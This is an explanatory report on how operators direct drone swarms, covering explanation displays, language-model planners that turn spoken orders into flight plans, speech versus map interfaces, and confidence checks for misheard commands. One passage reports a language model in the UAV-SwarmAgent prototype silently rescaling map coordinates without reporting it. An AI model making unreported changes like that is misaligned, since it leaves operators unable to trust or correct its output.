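A better test of an explanation is to rerun the planner with one fact changed. This shows what Cancro and colleagues call sensitivity, which is how different an input would have to be for the output to change. If the explanation is that drone 3 returned because of its battery, the software can repeat the decision with a full battery. If drone 3 still turns back, the battery wasn't the deciding reason. Engineers can do this many times before a mission, when nobody is waiting for an answer. They can also have an ordinary planning program choose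 the drones and use the language model only to put the program's recorded reasons into sentences, though the model could still misstate them.

The operator often doesn't need to know the reason for a plan. If she wants to know where the drones will go, a map preview drawn from their loaded routes shows her, however the routes were produced. She can see at a glance if two drones are routed to the wrong stream, which gives her a chance to catch a misunderstood order before takeoff. A simulation can add timing, battery use and places where drones will get in each other's way. These checks are better than a written explanation whenever the possible error is one of place or time and she has a few seconds to look.

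Neither a preview nor a simulation will show a crane that is missing from the map, and a simulation that uses the wrong wind will predict the wrong battery level. A preview can show that the routes leave out a field, but not why. If the software has wrongly treated the field as a no-fly zone, the operator needs an explanation to find that out. For a warm shape, the best check is usually to look at the picture.

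### What to put on the screen

These results support some fairly specific rules for the rescue team's display:

- Put the event and the response together, next to the drone on the map: "Low battery, returning". More of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's participants followed two events with labels like this than with detailed boxes. On average they correctly reported about four details however much was happening, so the researchers suggest four as the limit for an explanation.
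- Give the reason in a form the operator can compare with something she knows. Reasons helped Mercado's students reject bad plans, but the age of a fog report cancelled the benefit of knowing about the fog. If the wind estimate is old, the display should show what that does to drone 3's chances of getting home.
- Add uncertainty when it could change her decision and she has time to read it. It came with the best decisions in both vehicle-planning experiments, and with slower ones in the second.
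- Decide which events get a full explanation by what a mistake would cost, and not only by the drone's confidence. The simplified swarm display left out the detailed box when a drone was confident. In one video, the drone that falsely reported mist was confident, so viewers got the least help with the report that most needed checking.
- Put the evidence beside the claim, but keep the live video within easy reach. Some viewers looked at the still pictures in the explanation box instead of the video, and the software had picked those pictures.
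- Keep blinking signals for requests for help. When a drone with a mechanical failure needed someone to take control, a blinking icon accompanied the request, and six of the seven experienced participants noticed.
- Test a drone's self-assessments against its results before showing them to anyone. Conlon's participants followed random reports too, so an operator can't be expected to filter out bad ones during a search.

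## How does an order in plain language become a flight plan?

Before an operator can check a map preview for a misunderstood order, software has to turn her words into routes. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched the Orchestrator challenge, which offers companies up to $100 million in prizes for software that can do this for a whole fleet. DIU (2026) quoted a Marine general who wanted people to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

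Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives a sample order from the guidance for companies. The drones must "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking", unless some threat comes across a boundary called Line Bravo. Suppose an operator gives this order to four small drones hovering near a bridge, and her unit has drawn Line Bravo on its digital map, some way to the north.

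### One order, from speech to motors

A speech recogniser first turns the sound into text, and may mishear the name of the line. A command parser then sorts the text into fields:

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who | All four drones | Assumed, since the operator named none |
| Task | Hold position | The order |
| Priority | Save battery | The order |
| Ends when | A new order arrives or a threat crosses Line Bravo | The order |
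| Response to a threat | Unknown | Missing |

The most serious gap is that the order doesn't specify what the drones should do once the "unless" condition ends their wait. They could report the threat, follow it, retreat or attack it. A soldier would probably know which from the briefing. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls such unstated rules and priorities a "backplane" and argues that people can give short orders only because they share one. Software has only the rules and priorities that someone has built into it.

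Next, the software has to connect the words to places and objects, which roboticists call grounding. It can look up the coordinates of "Line Bravo" in the unit's map file. If somebody moved the line at noon and the drones still have the morning's file, they will watch the old line. The software also needs a rule for which direction of crossing counts. "Threat" has no coordinates, so the software has to translate it into something a detector can recognise, such as an armoured vehicle. A pickup truck full of armed men may then cross the line without being flagged.

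The software can now write a conditional plan:

- Stay at the assigned position.
- If an armoured vehicle crosses the line from north to south, alert the operator and keep the camera on it.
- If the battery falls to the level needed to get home safely, return.

The operator asked for neither the alert nor the return. A designer chose them as defaults, and a different designer might have chosen differently.

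The next step is to assign drones to the plan. Suppose each of the four can hover for 24 minutes before it has to return. If they all hover together, they can watch the line for 24 minutes. If they take turns, with one hovering while the other three wait on the ground, they can watch it for up to 96 minutes, minus the flight time lost to the battery used in takeoffs. Taking turns saves a lot of battery, but the operator may have wanted all four in the air. A planner that interprets "hold position" strictly, so that every drone must keep hovering, will never produce this plan.

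A feasibility check compares the plan with the batteries, the wind, the no-fly zones and the view from each position. It might show that no drone can see the line from where it is hovering. If the plan passes, each autopilot receives a position, a height and a few triggers. These instructions don't mention the bridge or the reason for waiting, so the autopilot can't detect when the plan stops making sense.

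Waiting for further tasking also works only if a new order can get through. Breaking Defense reports that the guidance requires the software to work over an unreliable radio link and to prevent "false assumptions of control". The operator at the bridge would need to see which drones she can still call back.

### Fixed phrases, plays and language models

Engineers divided the work into similar stages long before language models. MIT News described a 2004 system in which an interface translated a pilot's words, a scheduler turned them into tasks for an uncrewed aircraft, and another program calculated safe routes. The same year, Craparo and Feron's *Natural Language Processing in the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* described a system that used the standard phrases of air traffic control. Its simulator matched typed sentences to templates, checked consecutive orders for contradictions and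 asked the controller about any it found, much as a pilot would. The paper also reported the first known flight of a vehicle under natural-language control. The small vocabulary made orders easier to interpret, but the controller had to know the accepted phrases.

An operator can delegate more with fewer words by using plays, the prepared tactics that the OFFSET commanders used. Each play has a name, as in an American football playbook. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued that the operator and the software need a shared model of tasks, arranged from broad to detailed, so that the operator can delegate at whichever level she likes.

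Miller's *Delegation Architectures* shows how this worked in a prototype for combat drones. An operator who chose "Airfield Denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which she could mark on a map. The software was already programmed with the basic steps of flying in, attacking and flying out. She could hand over the rest after as few as five selections, or specify further details such as whether the aircraft should fly in formation. A planner then completed the plan or reported that it was impossible, for instance because the target was too far away for the fuel on board.

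Miller distinguishes five things a supervisor can delegate: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and priorities. The order at the bridge combines a simple plan (hold position) with a priority (save battery), which is one reason it is awkward to translate. Miller's prototype for combat drones handled plans and things to include, but not priorities.

Plays can also change during a mission. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes the US Air Force's IMPACT system, in which the operator can alter any part of a running play and the software reassigns vehicles. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005) reports experiments in which people used plays, manual waypoints or both to supervise up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. The paper reports a benefit from flexible delegation. But somebody has to prepare a suitable play beforehand,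 and the game had far fewer possible situations than a real mission.

Language models removed the need to anticipate every phrase. In an early study, *ChatGPT for Robotics*, Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a list of functions with descriptive names, such as one that flew a drone to a point, and asked it to write programs that used them. A person checked each program, by reading it or running it in a simulator, before it went to a robot. The researchers controlled a real drone and simulated ones this way.

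A system may ask about one ambiguity in an order and settle another by itself. In one simulation, the user asked for a flight to "the turbine" and ChatGPT asked which of the two turbines the user meant. The user chose one and asked the drone to stay 12 metres away from it along the map's X axis. That could mean either side of the turbine, and ChatGPT picked a side without asking.

Checking the programs took some skill too. ChatGPT wrote one to steer a drone around obstacles, but the user had to point out that the program ignored the drone's current heading when calculating each step. The published code seems to contain another mistake. Whenever something blocks the way, it turns the drone to the same heading, 30 degrees off the direction of the goal, so a drone facing a wide wall could stay there indefinitely. Vemprala and colleagues hoped people without technical training could use such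 a system, but few of those users would notice this mistake.

### A model that writes code

Code is the most flexible way to express an order. A program can easily include an "unless", a priority or a condition that nobody anticipated, but any part of it can contain an error. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model wrote all the code for a mission. One model changed the scale of the map coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. The researchers then moved the geometry into fixed tools that the model could call but not rewrite.

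In the finished system, an operator types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." A language model writes short programs to plan the search. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures as well as text, marks up to 15 points on an old aerial map. It places one on each building, or spreads them evenly across a forest or water. If it returns several building points in a perfectly even row, the software discards them as invented. The operator sees the points before launch. A fixed tool then divides them among the drones, starting with the farthest point and giving each one to the drone whose route would stay shortest. A small model on each drone checks the drone's pictures and reports any that seem to show the incident.

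The system located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions, or 95.7 per cent. In five of the 11 failures, the vision-language model had put no point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the onboard model didn't report it. The system did worst on road collisions, locating the incident in 11 of 15 missions.

These results are better evidence about searching than about understanding orders. Sautenkov and colleagues used one fixed sentence for each of four types of incident, so they didn't test how the system handles different wordings. They added the incidents to the maps artificially, left out wind, batteries and obstacles, and tuned the detector on the same maps they used for the test. Nobody acted as the operator. A mission counted as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident, but the median mission produced 37 pictures, which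 would take an operator about three minutes to look through at five seconds each. In the wildfire missions, typically more than two-fifths of the pictures showed no fire.

The number of drones made less difference than one might expect. The researchers fitted a formula to the average flight time for *N* drones:

flight time in seconds = 332 + 174/*N*

Most of the 332 seconds are spent flying out and back, which every drone has to do. A second drone saves 87 seconds, but a fifth saves only about 9. The operator writes one sentence however many drones she sends, so she can easily send more than the job needs.

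### A model that fills in a form

A designer can limit the damage from a language model's mistakes by having the model fill in fixed fields and leaving the planning to conventional software. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a design of this kind, in which a language model interprets the instruction, then separate components choose the places to visit, work out a path between them, fly it and monitor the flight.

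Ye, Luebbers and Gombolay, in *A Natural Language Interface for Multi-Constraint Spatiotemporal Planning*, combined a form with code to plan voyages for a simulated ship. Their language model tells a scheduler which places the ship must visit and which come first. The scheduler finds the quickest timetable that obeys constraints such as this one:

start at B ≥ start at A + time spent at A + travel time from A to B

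If the ship starts work at A at minute 10, stays for 5 minutes and needs 20 to reach B, it can't start at B before minute 35. The language model may specify the wrong places, but it can't produce a timetable in which the ship arrives too early. The model can also write its own rule for scoring routes, for instance to favour paths near the coast, so that part of the system is as flexible as code and carries the same risks.

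A form can express only the requests its designer provided for. The researchers compared their language interface with steering by hand and with menus connected to the same scheduler and route planner. The menus had no direct way to request every city east of the starting point, for example, so users had to find a workaround. The 30 participants reported less workload with the language interface than with either alternative. They also planned faster with it than with the menus, and their routes were about as efficient. But the comparison favoured language, because in two of the five types of task the researchers deliberately included requests that the menus couldn't express.

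The order at the bridge would cause the same trouble. If the form has no field for priorities, the parser may drop "conserve battery", and all four drones will hover until they have to return. A safer parser would show the operator any words it couldn't match to a field.

### A model that has to obey formal rules

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, went further and used formal rules to restrict what the language model could plan. The system, developed mainly at Peking University, directs robots in emergencies at a chemical plant. Its rules are in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. Many of the rules have this form:

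always: if a robot observes the event, the robots eventually complete the response

Other rules set priorities. Rescuing people comes before everything else, and gas fires come before liquid fires. Suppose the robots find a casualty, a gas fire, a liquid fire and a damaged tank. If they do one job at a time, there are 24 possible orders, but the rules permit only three:

1. Casualty, gas fire, liquid fire, tank
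2. Casualty, gas fire, tank, liquid fire
3. Casualty, tank, gas fire, liquid fire

The software converts the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each completed job moves the plan along an arrow to another state, and no arrow allows a job that would break the rules. In this example, the only arrow from the starting state is for the rescue, so it must come first. With several groups of robots, one group can repair the tank while another fights a fire.

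The software then retrieves the most similar case from a library of emergency procedures, and the language model uses it to work out the steps within each job. The model usually proposes several sequences of steps, and a conventional optimiser chooses one and assigns robots with the right skills. In one simulated gas fire, the preferred method needed a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the system switched to water, which a drone found 35 seconds later.

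Experts wrote the logical rules by hand from written emergency plans. The experiments therefore tested how well the system follows good rules. They did not test whether software could turn an operator's new sentence into a correct rule.

In the main simulation, one operator supervised 40 robots: 14 aircraft, 20 wheeled and tracked vehicles and 6 legged robots. The system handled 41 tasks in 11 minutes. It divided them into 155 subtasks and followed every rule about their order. The operator performed 140 actions on the interface, about one every five seconds, mostly to identify or check what the robots had seen. That rate would leave her little time for anything else, although the researchers describe her involvement as sparse.

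The researchers also compared the system with seven others in a simulation with more tasks. It completed 96 per cent of its tasks and the best of the others completed 76 per cent, a difference of 20 percentage points. The abstract's "26%" improvement is the relative gain. The system finished an average of 72.6 tasks, against 31.3 for the runner-up, LiP-LLM, which also combines a language model with a conventional scheduler. Systems that left the whole plan to language models often produced wrong steps or gave jobs to unsuitable robots. These results support dividing the work between a language model and conventional software, but they don't isolate the benefit of temporal logic, because the researchers left the logic in when they removed parts of their system one at a time.

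With the human checks removed, the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4, and the plan quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9. The formal rules were still in place but evidently couldn't make up for the missing operator.

### Eighteen volunteers

Eighteen people, three of them with relevant professional experience, planned missions by hand and with the system. With its help, the 15 non-specialists cut their average planning time from 101 seconds to 48, and their scores for plan quality rose from 7.9 to 9.0. The professionals scored 9.8 and corrected the system more often. The non-specialists may have made fewer corrections because they couldn't tell what needed correcting.

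The abstract's figure of a 49 per cent fall in "physiological stress" comes from the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Stress measured by heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance fell by 11.2 per cent. The researchers also report that the average number of interactions fell by 77 per cent, from 3.49 to 0.79. If those averages are per task, they are hard to reconcile with the main simulation, where 140 actions for 41 tasks is about 3.4 per task.

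These gains are relative to fully manual planning, so any competent planning software might have achieved some of them. The volunteers' success rate also rose from 59.4 to 87.6 per cent with practice, so the results fall some way short of the Pentagon's hope that service members could direct drones without special training.

In a much smaller trial with real robots, three operators supervised two drones, four wheeled vehicles and two legged robots in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes, and each operator stepped in about 16 times. Each operator had fewer than three robots on average, so the trial can't confirm that one person could manage 40 outside a simulator.

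### What a formal check guarantees

A plan that passes the software's check obeys the rules it was checked against. The software checks every step, however long the plan is, which no operator with five seconds per decision could do. It can also find rules that conflict. For example, if one rule keeps the drones at the bridge until a threat appears and another sends them home when their batteries are low, the software can report before takeoff that a long wait will break one of the rules.

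But the guarantee depends on the software receiving correct facts. In one test, Chen and colleagues' system classified green smoke as a useful resource until an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. A plan based on the wrong label could have passed every check. The guarantee also assumes that robots can do what the plan requires. The researchers acknowledge that this is optimistic, since legged robots still struggle to handle equipment while moving over rough ground.

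The rules can also be wrong. If a rule says the robots must "eventually" carry out a rescue, a rescue that starts an hour late still satisfies it, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Even a rule as sensible as putting rescue first can be wrong, for example when the casualty is lying beside a gas fire and the safest first step is to close the valve. A system that follows the rule strictly will leave the valve open until the rescue is over.

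Even experts can write a rule that differs from what they mean. The researchers wanted gas fires to come before liquid fires. But under the paper's own definitions of its abbreviations, that part of the published formula requires a gas flame to keep burning until a robot inspects the liquid fire. The diagram they derived from the formula has the intended order, so they may have used the flame's abbreviation to mean the job of fighting it.

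An operator at the bridge wouldn't see any formula. She might see a message that the plan has passed its checks, which would be true even if the software had looked up the wrong line. To catch that error, she needs to see Line Bravo on the map and remember where it should be.

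## Is speaking to drones better than pointing and clicking?

The operator at the bridge has to find Line Bravo on the map to check her spoken order, so she might wonder why she didn't just click on it to begin with. She has two choices to make, which people often treat as one. She can use her voice or her hands, and she can use her own words or a fixed set of options. All four combinations are possible:

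| | Fixed options | Free language |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Saying "air surveillance, Point Alpha" from a list of accepted phrases | Saying "keep an eye on the north gate until the convoy is inside" |
| Hands | Picking "air surveillance" from a menu and clicking on Point Alpha | Typing the sentence about the north gate |

If spoken sentences do better than menus in an experiment, the reason could be that operators have their hands free or that they can choose their own words. The two interfaces often use different planning software too, so the reason could also be a better planner. Ye and colleagues' ship-planning experiment avoided this last problem by connecting the language interface and the menus to the same planner.

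### What to say and what to point at

Words are good for expressing goals, conditions and priorities. The rescue operator can say, "Search the woods first, and if the wind gets up, bring everything home except the drone over the casualty." Saying that takes about eight seconds. With a menu, she would need separate settings for the priority, the condition and the exception.

Places and shapes are harder to put into words. To describe a search area with six corners, an operator could read out an eight-figure grid reference for each. That makes 48 digits, or 24 seconds at two digits a second, and one wrong digit moves a corner. With a mouse, she would just click on each corner. Clicking on one drone among fifty is also easier than describing it if she can see it on the map but doesn't know its number.

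*Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles* (Baber, Morin and colleagues, 2011) discusses two explanations for why combining speech with manual control might help. The first is that people have partly separate mental resources for spatial and verbal work, so they can steer a camera by hand while naming what it shows. The second is that people have a single pool of attention, so a second means of input mainly makes the tasks easier to schedule.

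To test combining voice with a gamepad, the researchers had 16 or 17 students (the paper gives both figures) operate the cameras of a simulated aircraft and a simulated ground vehicle. The vehicles followed their routes automatically while the students found numbered cubes, classified each number as odd or even, and responded to system warnings. The students responded to warnings most slowly with voice alone and fastest with both voice and a gamepad, but their workload ratings didn't differ between control methods. Given the choice, 13 of 17 moved the camera with the gamepad and classified the cubes by voice. In a second experiment, spoken responses to warnings became clearly slower as the number of vehicles rose from one to five, while gamepad responses slowed only a little.

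The test put speech at a disadvantage because each spoken command turned the camera by a small fixed amount, so students had to repeat commands to turn it further. A command such as "Look at the bridge" would have made better use of speech. The students also used the combined controls last, after practising with each separately, so practice may have helped them. However, the researchers found no significant improvement from one trial to the next.

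### Busy hands and busy ears

Early research at the US Air Force favoured speech. In a 2003 experiment by Draper and colleagues, summarised by Baber and colleagues, participants controlled a drone by hand while entering data. Speaking the data interfered less with the flying than entering it manually. In *Commercial Speech Recognition Technology in the Military Domain*, Williamson, Draper and Calhoun (2005) also reported a comparison of speech with manual input at a simulated drone station, and concluded that speech technology had clear military benefits if properly applied.

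Speech has an obvious advantage for someone steering an aircraft, who has little attention or movement to spare for a keyboard. Autopilots steer the rescue operator's drones, so her hands are free, but her voice and ears may be busier because she also has to talk to the ground team.

Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018) compared touch, voice and the two together in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*. Participants played a commander aboard a Black Hawk helicopter, supervising two simulated helicopters and three drones. They classified aerial photographs, watched for instrument warnings and answered the radio. They did better on every task with touch, or with touch and voice together, than with voice alone, and reported less workload and better situation awareness. A commander can't easily answer the radio and dictate to a drone at the same time.

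### 388 orders, three of them spoken

At the Air Force's IMPACT station, operators could start a play with a mouse, with a touchscreen, or by pressing a pedal while speaking a set phrase. In the first of two experiments, six people with experience of drones or base security directed six simulated vehicles for 20 minutes. Only two used speech to start plays, and both still clicked the mouse to confirm. Among correctly completed plays, average times for mouse and speech differed by just 2.5 seconds. One person tried the touchscreen but never completed a play with it.

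The developers then expanded the speech system from 84 words to 322 and gave eight new operators a full day of training. Each directed 12 simulated vehicles in two one-hour missions. Together they started 385 plays with the mouse, three by voice and none by touch. Seven of the eight used a menu that opened when they right-clicked a place or vehicle and listed only the plays that suited it. Two operators who used speech didn't confirm their orders right away and went on to start other plays. The spoken plays took an average of 14 minutes to complete.

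Speech had several disadvantages here. The recogniser got more than a fifth of the words wrong even when operators used accepted phrases, and some operators hadn't fully learned the phrases. Operators sat at a desk with their hands free, and they started a play only about once every two and a half minutes, so saving a few seconds on each would hardly have mattered. The touchscreen icons were also too small. The selectable area of each play icon was 6 to 8 millimetres across, and the US military standard recommends 15. Levulis's participants did well with touch, so the IMPACT result is weak evidence against touchscreens in general.

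But the same operators often chose speech to ask questions. When the commander wanted to know how soon a vehicle could be somewhere, the operators could ask the software, "Which vehicle can get to the flight line the fastest?" Clicking on a map can identify the flight line but can't ask for the fastest vehicle. The operators got most of the information for such queries by voice, even though the speech recogniser was poor.

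Several operators in the first experiment liked the idea of speech, especially the security staff, who found the phrases similar to their usual radio calls. But they still used the mouse more, so a questionnaire alone would have made speech look more useful than it was.

### Language models compared with what?

The IMPACT operators had to use set phrases, so their results don't show how useful speech would be with a language model. Recent studies have tested systems that use one, but have mostly compared them with something other than a good map interface.

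*Chat with UAV* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes UAV-GPT, in which one language model plans a task from a spoken or typed request and another turns the plan into commands. In the user study, sixty people with a background in drones or robotics watched recorded clips of completed tasks and chose the ones they preferred, but none of them directed a drone.

Only 20 of the 60 viewers compared UAV-GPT with a conventional ground station, the software pilots use to plan and monitor flights. The other 40 compared it with two other language-model systems. The 20 chose UAV-GPT 55 times out of 100, close to an even split. For complex tasks that also needed tools such as obstacle avoidance, they slightly preferred the ground station, by 13 choices to 11. The viewers could judge how well a drone flew, but they had not given it the order themselves, so their choices are poor evidence of whether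 speaking is better than clicking.

The ten operators in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, by Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), did direct drones, though only in a simulator. Three drones mapped a disaster area, searched it for survivors and relayed radio signals. The system, LLM-CRF, accepts speech and marks on images, then proposes a plan that the operator can approve or correct. The average mission took 463 seconds, compared with 1,295 when operators worked manually, and the success rate was 94 per cent against 87. Workload on the NASA-TLX fell from 71.2 to 28.3. (The abstract calls this a drop of 42.9 per cent, but it is 42.9 points, or 60 per cent.)

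In the LLM-CRF experiment, "manually" meant writing and debugging a Python program, so the result shows that LLM-CRF was easier than programming. The experiment did not compare it with a map or menu interface, and a rescue team would be unlikely to write code while somebody was missing. The Peking University volunteer trial had a similar weakness because its baseline was fully manual.

Ji and colleagues' tests of other versions are more useful because they show how much the language interface depended on the planning and checking behind it. With the basic language model, which lacked the stored rescue knowledge and worked examples, only 11 per cent of missions succeeded, and workload was almost as high as with programming. With the knowledge and examples but no chance for the operator to correct the plan, 62 per cent succeeded, and half of the failures involved wind that arose during the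 mission. Letting operators review and correct plans took an extra 76 seconds on average and raised success to 94 per cent. It is unclear whether review made their work easier, because workload with review is lower in the paper's results table but higher in its text.

In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model as an assistant for triage (sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment). Seven people monitored a simulated drone live and responded to prompts, once with ordinary displays and once with added AI guidance, in a task that lasted about five minutes. Participants supervised the mission, and the study didn't compare spoken orders with a map.

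On a five-point scale, participants' average rating for mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 with the AI, effort from 2.43 to 1.43, and frustration from 2.86 to 1.86. All the starting ratings were below the midpoint, so the task was probably quite easy. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 4.64 out of 5 and the clarity of its communication at 4.50, but they had nothing to compare it with because the ordinary displays had no assistant. Saha and colleagues, who describe their results as preliminary, did not report how well people did the task, so the prompts may have made the work more pleasant without improving anyone's decisions.

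### Spoken alerts

The software can also speak to the operator. An operator studying drone 3's picture may miss a red icon at the edge of the screen but hear "Drone 5, low battery" in her headset. Baber and colleagues cite research in which people could take in sound while continuing a visual task. They add that this helps only if the sounds don't interfere with other audible warnings.

Sound also takes up attention. Task & Purpose gives the example of turning down a car radio to see better. Heath Jones, a neuroscientist at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, told the magazine that processing background sound makes the task at hand a little harder.

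Spoken messages also have to be played one at a time. If three drones need help at once and each message lasts six seconds, the operator hears the start of the third message only after 12 seconds. On a status board, she could see all three at once and decide which mattered most. If the ground team calls during the messages, she may miss part of what they say. These are good reasons to reserve speech for short alerts that need action soon and to put the details on the screen. The IMPACT station answered spoken questions both aloud and in text, so an operator who missed the spoken answer could still read it.

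### Speaking while pointing

Designers often recommend combining speech with a map because some instructions are easier to say and others are easier to draw. The rescue operator could draw a loop around some trees and say, "Two of you search here, but stay above the branches." The loop shows where to search, and the words specify how many drones to send and how low they can fly.

Taylor, Purman and colleagues (2015) studied how operators would give orders if no menu restricted them, then built a system that lets a user draw on a map while speaking (*Multi-modal interaction for UAS control*). If the software fails to recognise the words or needs more information, it prompts the user for what is missing. Chandarana, Meszaros and colleagues (2018) combined speech with hand gestures instead of drawing, using the gestures to set the general shape of each part of a flight path.

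The evidence supports adding manual controls to a speech interface more strongly than it supports adding speech to a manual one. Both Baber's students and Levulis's participants did better with combined controls than with voice alone. But Levulis and colleagues report no advantage for the combination over touch alone, and IMPACT operators who had all three methods hardly used two of them. The best evidence that speech adds something to manual control is the faster response to warnings in Baber's first experiment. A combined interface may still be worth having for the occasional order that is hard to give by clicking, as long as the operator can give the rest by hand.

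### A fair test

A stopwatch that stops when the operator finishes speaking will favour speech, because it leaves out the time she spends on checks and corrections:

average time per order = time to give it + time to check it + (error rate × time to correct it)

A spoken order can be quicker to give than a mouse order but slower overall once checking and corrections are counted. Suppose a spoken order takes 4 seconds to give and 3 to check, and one in five needs a 15-second correction. The average is 4 + 3 + (0.2 × 15) = 10 seconds. If the same order takes 8 seconds with a mouse and 1 to check, and one in fifty needs a 10-second correction, the average is 9.2 seconds. Speech would be faster only if fewer than about 15 per cent of spoken orders needed correcting. In an early comparison of speech with a scroll bar, the computer scientist Alexander Rudnicky found that the time spent correcting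 errors cancelled the speed advantage of speech, though people still preferred to speak.

A fair test would compare four interfaces that use the same planner and autopilots: fixed spoken phrases, free speech, fixed options selected by hand, and typed sentences. If typed sentences worked as well as spoken ones, the benefit would come from the wording. If fixed spoken phrases worked as well as free speech, the benefit would more likely come from keeping the hands free. Researchers would train operators to the same standard on each interface, vary the order of use, and take the tasks from real searches so that they favored neither maps nor sentences.

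The operators would also need to work in realistic noise, with rotors, wind and a ground team that expected answers over the radio. The researchers would have to make some orders go wrong on purpose, for instance by having the software send two drones to the south stream after the operator had named or clicked on the north one. They could then measure how long she took to notice and how far the drones had flown by the time she turned them round.

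## How can a misheard or ambiguous order be caught before drones act?

An operator might take a minute to notice that a drone is following the wrong stream, and at 10 metres a second the drone will have flown 600 metres by then. Checking the order before the drone leaves takes a few seconds. But orders go wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss another.

| Type of error | The order | What happens |
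|---|---|---|
| Misheard words | "Report" | The speech recogniser writes "abort", and the drones fly home |
| Wrong drone | "Send that one up the valley" | The software picks drone 3, but she was looking at drone 5 |
| Unclear place | "Check the stream again" | The valley has two streams, and the drones search the wrong one |
| "Stop" taken as an abort | "Stop" | She wants the drones to hover, but they fly home |
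| Missing condition | "Go lower once the helicopter has left" | The software drops everything after "lower", and the drone descends at once |
| Understood but unwise | "Bring them all home" | All five return, including the one watching over the casualty |

Reading the transcript would reveal the "abort" error but not the wrong stream, because in that case the transcript contains exactly what she said. It also wouldn't reveal a problem when she recalls all five drones, because the software interpreted that order correctly.

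### Sorting orders by confidence

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, describe a system from Mälardalen University in Sweden that decides whether to carry out a spoken order or query it. A speech recogniser writes down the words, and a small language model on a local computer sorts them into four fields. For "Drone two, inspect the bridge", they might be:

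- Intent: inspect, which is one of 13 permitted actions.
- Target: drone two. The system accepts five individual drones, three teams or the whole fleet.
- Parameters: the bridge.
- Confidence: 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the model's rating of its own interpretation.

The system compares the confidence with two thresholds. It carries out the order if the confidence is at or above the upper threshold, asks the operator to confirm if it is between the two, and asks her to repeat the order if it is below the lower one. It rejects orders that a drone can't carry out in its current state, such as landing when it is already on the ground. If an order could apply to more than one drone, the system asks which one she means. Critical orders, such as an abort, need confirmation however high the confidence.

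The model also corrects words the recogniser has confused with others that sound similar. In tests, the recogniser turned "two" into "too", "red" into "read" and "show feed" into "Sophie". The model uses context to recover the likely order, then lowers its confidence in that order by at least 0.1. If the upper threshold were 0.85, a correction might lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, and the operator would have to confirm the order. Ameri and colleagues don't give their thresholds, so readers can't tell how often this would happen.

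The researchers ran 10,000 iterations of the test on synthetic speech in 14 voices with 11 regional accents, with and without background noise. To imitate an overloaded operator, they left the drone's name out of 15 per cent of the orders. They also changed 5 per cent of the harmless orders into critical ones, for example "report" into "abort".

| | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, corrected | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
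|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent right | 84.8% | 91.5% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Target right | 57.4% | 75.4% | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Both right | 50.6% | 70.5% | 42.5% | 62.9% |
| Catastrophic failure rate | 0.320 | 0.074 | 0.414 | 0.153 |

Phonetic correction helped a lot, but even with clean audio the system got the intent or the target wrong in three orders out of ten. It had more trouble with the target than with the intent, partly because numbers and colours sound like many other words.

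The catastrophic failure rate is harder to interpret. Ameri and colleagues define it as the proportion of "erroneously executed critical commands", such as an unintended abort or landing, but don't say what it is a proportion of. It is unlikely to be a proportion of all orders, because the rate in noise without correction was 41.4 per cent, while the system got the intent wrong in only 24 per cent of orders. The figure of 0.153 therefore doesn't mean that 15 orders in 100 ended in an unwanted abort or landing. It is more useful to compare the rates with and without correction, which cut them by 77 per cent in clean audio and 63 per cent in noise. The test had no operator to answer the mandatory confirmation, so the rates also seem to leave out that step, which would stop the system from aborting by mistake without an operator's "yes".

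The system also confused "abort", which makes a drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. Phrases such as "halt" could mean either. Phonetic correction can't fix this, because the recogniser has already transcribed the right word. A team can agree on distinct commands in advance, and the results suggest that long, unusual words work better. The system nearly always recognised "altitude", even in noise, but it did worst with "zoom", once transcribing an order for drone four to zoom as "Drone person".

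### What the questions cost

Suppose an operator gives 100 orders and the software misreads ten of them. A check that flags 80 per cent of misreadings and 15 per cent of correct readings will stop eight errors and let two through. It will also raise an average of 13.5 needless questions (15 per cent of 90). The operator has 21.5 questions to answer, which takes nearly two minutes at five seconds each, and only 37 per cent of the questions concern a real error.

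A stricter confidence threshold catches more errors but leads to more needless questions. Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users*. They recorded 29 pairs of French-speaking students, one flying a small drone and the other giving directions from another room. Their software classified each utterance as one of six directions or as no command, and got 82 per cent right. A confidence threshold of 0.636 flagged 72.7 per cent of its errors.

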